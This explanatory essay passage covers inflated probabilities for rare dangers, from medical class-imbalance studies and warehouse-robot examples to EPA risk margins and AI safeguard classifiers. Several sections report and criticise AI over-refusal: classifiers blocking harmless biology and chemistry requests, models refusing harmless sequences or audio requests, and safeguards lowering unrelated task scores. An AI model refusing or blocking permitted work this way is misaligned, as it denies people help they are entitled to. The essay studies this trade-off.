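The study simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an event that affected 1%, 10% or 30% of patients. For each one, it trained logistic regression models on 2,000 simulated datasets and tested them on 100,000 new patients.

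Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the constant that has to be added to a model's log odds to make its predictions correct on average. The ideal value is zero, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, they were close to what the odds formula predicts for a model trained on equal numbers:

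| Patients with the event | Intercept predicted by the odds formula | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means that the estimated odds are about 90 times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of about 48%. Balancing also did not improve how well the models ranked patients with the event above those without it. The balanced models identified more of the patients who had the event, but moving the decision threshold of an unbalanced model gave similar results.

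Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. With a model trained on balanced data, referring every woman whose predicted risk was above a threshold of 30% or more would have been worse than referring nobody.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to six algorithms. In all 18 simulated scenarios, models trained on the original data were calibrated at least as well as those trained on balanced data, with some exceptions for particular algorithms. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often stayed well calibrated when the researchers duplicated the rare cases, but the same combination overestimated the risk of death on real intensive-care data. Balancing slightly improved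 how two algorithms ranked patients by risk when only 2% had the event.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons on real data, covering ten clinical datasets, 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. Balancing did not generally improve ranking, and it raised the median Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, duplicating those cases raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Forecasting 4% for everyone would have scored about 0.038.

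Researchers who propose new balancing methods rarely check for this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 experimental studies of SMOTE and related methods, none of which reported a measure of calibration.

Adding a missing event can still be useful despite these results. The medical datasets already contained real cases, and duplicating a case adds no information about what the disease looks like. SMOTE can't help with an absent event, because it needs at least two real examples to interpolate between. A dummy on the floor, however, gives the robot's model new information. For the engineers, the results mean that the model's probabilities will be far too high unless someone corrects them.

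### When the formula fails

The odds formula assumes that adding examples changes only how common the event is, not what it looks like. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested a correction for models trained on data balanced by discarding or duplicating real cases. The correction generally improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients.

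Synthetic cases are harder to correct for. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Zewen Liu (2026) applied the odds formula to models trained with SMOTE on five small datasets. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. *Isotonic recalibration*, which learns a new scale for the predictions from separate real data, reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu suggests that the formula failed because the synthetic cases changed what the event looked like. Another possible reason is that SMOTE had barely raised the error. If the models had only partly learned the exaggerated frequency, the formula would overcorrect.

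The warehouse engineers could have a similar problem if every dummy is the same size and lies in the same brightly lit aisle, because the model may learn to recognise the dummy or the lighting. King and Zeng describe comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care, and a model can mistake that difference for a sign of cancer. The engineers should therefore vary the dummies and film the empty floor in the same aisles and lighting.

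Even without synthetic cases, the formula can magnify small differences between models. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in part of Alberta, Canada. Each record covered a 10-by-10-kilometre area on one day, and only 0.06% of the training records included a fire. They kept every record with a fire and between 1% and 10% of the others, trained random forests, and applied the correction. The highest forecast of the total number of fires was more than 40% above the lowest, although the models differed only in settings that should not have affected the total.

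A simulation by Phelps and colleagues shows one reason for this. Two forests trained on 3% of the ordinary cases gave top predictions of 98.4% and 95.2%, which the correction lowered to 64.9% and 37.3%. The gap widened because the formula multiplies odds, and near certainty a small difference in probability is a large difference in odds.

Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead, as Liu does. But this requires real examples of the event, and the warehouse has none. The engineers could check the formula on a similar event that does occur, such as a worker kneeling in the aisle. They would make that event more frequent in training, apply the correction, and compare the result with the event's real rate. A 40% error would affect the robot much less than an error in the real rate assumed for the dangerous event, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

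### Learning the response without the false frequency

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn the wrong frequencies of events from a *curriculum*, a program that keeps choosing the training environments the agent can learn most from. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains on many icy roads because they are difficult. The car may then overestimate how common ice is and drive slowly in fine weather.

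The false frequency affects the agent's best action only when the agent can't tell what situation it is in. If the robot can see the whole aisle, it can see whether a person is on the floor, so it doesn't matter how often training put one there. At a blind corner, it has to rely on the frequencies it learned. If training put someone behind one corner in ten, the robot would slow down at every blind corner.

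Engineers could avoid this by always drawing the hidden facts at their real frequencies, but the agent would then get little practice with rare dangers. SAMPLR, a method by Jiang and colleagues, still lets the curriculum select difficult environments. At each step, a second simulator copies the current situation and redraws the hidden facts according to their real frequencies, given everything the agent has observed so far. The agent learns from the reward and next state in this second simulator, so it practises often in difficult places while learning how often each outcome would really occur there.

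They tested this in a racing game with invisible patches of ice. Under the assumed real frequencies, about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table gives average scores on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not trained on:

| Training method | Real frequencies | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tracks at real frequencies | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Curriculum without correction | 543 | 43 | −115 |
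| Curriculum with ice drawn at real frequencies | 618 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

SAMPLR did about as well as the best alternative when ice appeared at its real frequency, and much better on very icy tracks. Extra practice with ice improved the agent's driving without making it too cautious on ordinary tracks.

Agents trained with the uncorrected curriculum saw less ice than they would have at real frequencies, probably because they had more points to gain on ice-free tracks. This is a different error from the one in the cautious car example, and it means engineers can't assume that a curriculum designed to find difficult cases will overrepresent the dangerous ones.

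SAMPLR needs the real frequencies, or an estimate of them, and a simulator that can restart from any state. If the engineers set the frequency of a person behind a blind corner to zero, the second simulator will always show an empty corner, and the robot will learn to take it at full speed. The engineers therefore have to supply a minimum probability here too.

### Exaggerating dangers in tests

Engineers can also make dangerous events more frequent when they test a finished system. Suppose they test the robot in 10,000 simulated runs, with a person on the floor in 1,000 of them, and it hits the person 20 times. They can estimate from this that the robot hits about 2% of the people in its path, without knowing how often people really lie there. If the real probability of a person being there is 0.0001 per run, the probability of a collision is 0.02 × 0.0001, or two in a million runs. With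 people on the floor only that often, 10,000 runs would most likely have included no collisions.

DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, describes a 2026 method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method is for cases where engineers don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It first builds a quick statistical approximation of the simulator and uses it to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It then runs more tests where failures seem likely and corrects for the extra tests with importance sampling. Finally, it calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level.

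Some of the tests still use conditions drawn at their real frequencies, in case the approximation has missed a danger. This also limits the weight of any single result. If a tenth of the tests are of this kind, no weight can exceed 10.

The researchers tried the method on a car that had to brake behind another vehicle and a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. In both cases it gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing. But DNV notes that the limits hold only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate. In the warehouse, if people lie on the floor ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true probability of a collision will be ten times their estimate, however many simulated runs they do.

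## What overestimation costs, and where the caution belongs

Suppose the warehouse engineers estimate from injury records that someone lies in the robot's path in five of every million runs. This is half the break-even probability, so the robot should go at full speed. The engineers still want it to slow down. They could give it a higher probability than they believe, or keep their best estimate and count a collision as worse.

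### Two places to put the caution

Either change has the same effect on the robot's choice:

| Change | Expected loss at full speed | Cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000005 × 1,000,000 = 5 | 10 |
| Probability multiplied by ten | 0.00005 × 1,000,000 = 50 | 10 |
| Harm multiplied by ten | 0.000005 × 10,000,000 = 50 | 10 |

Lowering the break-even probability from 0.00001 to 0.000001 would also make the robot slow down.

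The equivalence fails when the probability is zero, because the expected harm stays zero however much the harm is multiplied. The estimate has to be positive, but it needn't be an overestimate. After 30,000 runs without the event, for example, the rule of succession gave an average probability of 0.000033. People who object to inflated probabilities therefore have no reason to defend a learned zero, which is too low even as a best estimate.

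Once the estimate is positive, where extra caution belongs depends on the reason for it. If the engineers doubt the estimate itself, they should account for that doubt in the probability, which they can do by averaging the values it might have, weighted by how likely each one is. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) gives an example in which scientists are 90% confident that a chemical's cancer risk is one in 100,000 and 10% confident that it is one in 10,000. The average is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the more likely figure but only about a fifth of the higher one.

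If the engineers instead think 1,000,000 units understates how bad it is to hit someone, they should raise the penalty. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to choosing between two reading programmes. A school that cares most about its poor pupils should give their progress more weight, but it has no reason to exaggerate how much they will learn.

Confusing the two reasons has side effects. If the engineers multiply the penalty by ten to make up for one doubtful probability, the robot also becomes ten times as careful around workers standing in the aisle, even though the engineers may know well how often that happens. But if they bought the planner from a supplier and can't change its penalties, raising the probability may be the only way to make the robot more cautious.

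### When someone else uses the number

A raised probability can mislead people who use it for a different purpose. With 100,000 runs a day, the best estimate implies that the company's robots will come across about 15 people on the floor each month, while the raised value implies 150. A safety manager who knows only the raised value and finds 14 cases in the month's log may conclude that the robots failed to detect more than 130 people, and replace working sensors.

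Comparisons also go wrong when the numbers contain different safety margins. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A causes twice as much cancer as B. If assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator using these figures will control the wrong substance more strictly. If the two are competing pesticides, banning B will also lead farmers to use more of A.

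The robot could make the same mistake when choosing between two routes. Long records show that someone lies in the path in 20 of every million runs on the first route. The best estimate for the second is five in a million, but the engineers have raised it to 50. The robot will therefore take the first route, where it is four times as likely to meet someone on the floor as on the second.

People may also stop trusting the estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who learn that assessors always inflate risks will discount the estimates and rely on other considerations, such as what an industry can afford. Uber's engineers delayed their test car's braking by a second because they worried about false alarms.

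Some probabilities are inflated by an unstated margin. A model trained with a dummy on the floor in every tenth run will greatly overestimate how often people lie there, and someone who sees only its output can't tell by how much.

### Margins that multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote about cancer risks, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in stages: how much of a substance enters the environment, how much of it reaches people, and how much cancer each dose causes. They found a tendency to overestimate at every stage. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its estimates of the highest individual risk assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold.

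Each choice may seem reasonable, but the errors multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate will be 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who tried only two values for each of three factors got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Using a cautious limit for each factor can have an even larger effect than doubling it. Suppose the chance of the robot hitting someone is the product of three uncertain numbers: how often people enter an aisle, how often someone there ends up on the floor, and how often the sensors miss them. Assume that the three are independent and that each has a *lognormal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The 95th percentile of each is then e^1.645, or about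 5.2 times its median. If three engineers each report their 95th percentile and a fourth multiplies them, the result is:

e^(3 × 1.645) ≈ 139 times the median

This is much higher than the 95th percentile of the product, because all three numbers are unlikely to be very high at once. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √3, so its 95th percentile is:

e^(√3 × 1.645) ≈ 17 times the median

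Each engineer meant to accept a 5% chance that the true value was higher than their figure, but their combined figure has only about a one in 450 chance of being too low. They could avoid this by passing on their full distributions and adding a margin once, at the end. To compare expected losses, they need the average of the product, which is about 4.5 times the median.

Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* suggests that Congress may be wrong to think risk experts are overcautious. In it, Adam Finkel, who directed health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, pointed out that newer environmental threats are often no less serious than a burning river or thick smog, but are harder to measure and eliminate.

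One of Nichols and Zeckhauser's own examples gives this side some support, because it shows that an official risk estimate can be much too low as well as too high. When the EPA decided in 1985 to tighten its limit on lead in petrol, critics objected that this might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than the public's. The tighter lead limit was estimated to prevent up to 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease, but that estimate left out women, nonwhite men, and white men outside the ages of 40 to 59.

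The mismatch did no harm in this case, because even the inflated estimate for benzene from petrol stations was fewer than four cancer cases a year. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it an open question whether cautious estimates increase or reduce risk overall.

An upper limit can also be too low when the uncertainty is very large. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 4 instead of 1, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is about 720 times the median, but the average is about 2,980 times the median because it includes a small chance of enormous values. An engineer who used the 95% limit would underestimate the expected loss. The average is the right number for the decision, but it depends heavily on the shape of the extreme tail, where there are few data or none.

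The Mercatus Center (2012), a research centre at George Mason University, complained that US regulators still mixed policy choices into their risk assessments, and that this distorted their estimates of what regulations would achieve.

### What caution has cost in AI

In the bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails prevented most deaths but also lost most of the reward. Developers of language models face the same trade-off when they try to block dangerous requests, because they will also block some harmless ones.

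For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to detect text describing injuries. A missed injury stood in for a catastrophic failure, and the aim was to avoid even one. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on new examples designed to fool it, and its performance on ordinary examples did not get worse. This early result was encouraging, but the task was deliberately simple, so it gave little idea of how much such a filter would hurt a company with millions of customers.

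Anthropic has since published refusal and computation figures for classifiers that check conversations with its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved method with the same rules reduced this to about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Wrongly blocked requests increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

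*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced both the share of traffic flagged and the computing power needed. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the team's earlier design. That design used about 50% more computing power than the 2025 type of system, so the new system used roughly 1/27 as much as the 2025 type.

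Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but here a false alarm leads only to a second check. Overestimating a danger does much less harm when the first response to it is minor. The warehouse engineers could do something similar by letting a very sensitive floor sensor switch on a second camera instead of stopping the robot.

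Whether a refusal rate of 0.05% is acceptable depends on what a refusal costs. The chatbot in the earlier example gave 100 dangerous answers per billion queries, and each did $100,000 of damage. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of those queries would block 500,000 of them. If it stopped all 100 dangerous answers, it would prevent $10 million of damage and block about 5,000 harmless queries for each dangerous one. Ignoring the cost of computing, it would be worth using as long as the average needless refusal cost less than $20.

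A classifier can also have a low average block rate while blocking a small group of users often. If biologists sent one of every 1,000 queries, and the classifier blocked half of theirs and no others, the overall block rate would be only 0.05%.

Biologists did bear much of the burden when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. (The 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered more subjects.) At launch, the safeguards sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model, so users got a weaker answer instead of none.

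Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and reduced these diversions by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the original classifier also blocked a *safety margin* of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It also says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, as well as work that could serve good or harmful purposes, such as virology and toxicology. If so, most of the original diversions were unnecessary once Anthropic could tell the harmless requests from the others.

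Another of Fable 5's safeguards limited help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic hid it at first but later made it visible, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard also makes false alarms harder to measure, because users can't report a restriction they don't know about.

The effect of safeguards is usually hard to separate from other differences between models. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which can be compared directly because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

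### Testing for needless refusals

*Over-refusal* is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because of the word "kill". *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two standard tests: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on ten public sets of prompts and found that the classic over-refusal tests were nearly saturated, so they do little to distinguish current models.

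The problem persists in less familiar settings. The legal study found that small models refused more often when their instructions gave them a legal context. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input and found that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The same model could refuse at noticeably different rates under different general instructions. A model that rarely refuses harmless requests on an old test may therefore still refuse them often in a new setting.

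Refusals of harmless requests mean little without the refusals of harmful ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen, some for toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 were for a toxin, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 450 harmless sequences for each toxin and Opus 4.8 about 86. Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it gave no protection. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger in a sequence.

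### Safeguards against a danger that nobody has ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than before, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. The safeguards, called ASL-3, make it harder to steal a model or misuse it for weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some tests related to weapons, so the company could not rule out the need for the safeguards. Anthropic also wanted them working before they became essential. It was still testing the model, and said it might go back to the old safeguards if the new ones proved unnecessary.

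Anthropic said it did not yet know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and chose to protect the model as if it had. Its caution affected the decision but not the estimate, so anyone who later used the assessment for another purpose would not start from an inflated figure.

However, saying that one "could not rule out" a danger does not give its probability. Nobody can completely rule out most dangers, and a developer that fully guarded against all of them could not release anything. Anthropic limited the burden of its precautions by restricting its classifiers to biological weapons at first, and by letting vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

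Anthropic later rewrote the policy behind this decision, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The rewrite came out in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they rely largely on the company's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The notes on the ASL levels are in an appendix.

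Precautionary safeguards have nevertheless continued. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic said it was, as a precaution, treating the model as having reached the lower threshold. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went further and judged that this newer model had reached it.

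The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it made the same judgement about the newer model "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, knowing this would block some harmless work. The version released in November has strong safeguards in both fields, and Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

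Precautions like these may last too long, because the harm they do is hard to see. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about withholding a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI developer has a similar incentive. People will blame the developer if its model helps someone build a weapon, but they will rarely hear about a treatment delayed because a classifier blocked a researcher's question.

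### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A more general objection is that if every conceivable event has a positive probability, a harmful enough event will determine every decision. Suppose someone suggests that a robot running at full speed could start a chain of accidents that kills all eight billion people on Earth. At 1,000,000 units per person, the harm would be 8 × 10^15 units. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss is 8,000 units per run, or 800 times the loss from slowing down. Someone else could then invent a worse catastrophe that begins when a robot slows down. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets someone's money by making an enormous promise or threat without evidence.

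One reply is that doing nothing also has risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule against creating risks "leads in no directions at all", because in the cases that matter every option, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment. A parked robot might fail to deliver medicine, and someone could invent an equally unlikely chain of events leading from there to the end of the world. The two stories cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil, but only if there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. If there is even slight evidence for one of them, a large enough harm will again dominate the decision.

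Another reply is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in 100 million. This can go badly wrong if the engineers apply the cutoff to each run separately, because the robot would then ignore a danger with a probability of one in 200 million per run. The company's robots make about 36.5 million runs a year, so the chance of the disaster happening within a year would be about 17%. The engineers have to apply the cutoff to the combined probability across all the robots' runs, and someone has to choose the period those runs cover.

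The engineers could instead cap the harm that any event can count for. With a cap of a billion units, the loss from 1,000 deaths, a danger with a probability below one in 100 million can never justify a precaution that loses 10 units. But the robot would then treat the deaths of 1,000 people and of a million people as equally bad.

A more attractive reply is to assign lower probabilities to claims of greater harm. If each tenfold increase in the claimed harm makes the event at least ten times less likely, the expected loss stops growing. Real dangers may not follow this pattern, but it shows the problem with giving every unseen event the same minimum probability. A bruised ankle and the end of the world would then be equally likely, so the worst outcome anyone can imagine would always have the largest expected loss. Engineers should therefore reserve a minimum probability for events with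 a plausible cause that they can describe and investigate.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, but the case for slowing down near a blind corner doesn't depend on a full answer. People do fall over in warehouses, engineers can estimate how often from injury records, and the harm from hitting one person is large but limited. The objection is much stronger against a precaution justified by an enormous harm when there is almost no evidence of how likely that harm is.

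### Keeping both numbers on record

Engineers can avoid most of the confusion over inflated probabilities by never letting a raised value replace the best estimate. They should keep both, with the reason for the difference. For the warehouse robot, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A person lying in the robot's path |
| Model's original value | 0, after 30,000 clean runs |
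| Best estimate | 0.000005, from injury records |
| Raised value | 0.00005 |
| Reason for raising it | The injury records come from warehouses with no night crew |
| Permitted use | Choosing the robot's speed |
| Cost to measure | Time lost to needless slowdowns |
| Rule for lowering it | Use the 95% upper limit from real runs once it falls below 0.00005 |

The safety manager who wants to know how many people the robots should find each month can now use the best estimate. An engineer who combines this risk estimate with others can see that it already includes a margin, and won't add a second margin for the same reason.

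A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that the raised value is too high. Even if the value were exactly right, 19,999 out of every 20,000 slowdowns would be for an empty floor. The engineers should measure how much time each slowdown loses and compare it with the 10 units they assumed. If a slowdown loses 100 units, the break-even probability rises to 0.0001, and the robot should go at full speed even with the raised value. They should also check whether workers have started to override the robot.

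Developers can measure some of this before a safeguard affects anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, and counted what it flagged. The warehouse engineers could similarly have the robot record when it would have slowed down, while a person watches the aisle.

The company should set the rule for lowering the value before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose a rule to fit them. Under the rule in the table, the raised value starts to fall after 60,000 clean runs, when the rule of three gives 0.00005, and reaches the break-even probability after 300,000. If the robots find one person on the floor, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and reaching break-even takes about 474,000 runs. At 100,000 runs a day, the company could collect that many within a week, but runs from a single week are far from independent.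 The rule should therefore also require runs from every shift and season.

Some safeguards keep developers from collecting the evidence that would justify relaxing them. When a chatbot blocks a request, its developer can't observe whether the answer would have done harm, whereas a robot that slows down can still record whether anyone was on the floor. The chatbot's developer could gather evidence by having experts review a sample of the blocked requests, or by monitoring vetted users who have fewer restrictions.

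The record should also list the changes that would raise the value again. If the night crew starts cleaning under the racks after 300,000 runs without an incident, the engineers should restore the value of 0.00005 for the night shift and restart its run count from zero.
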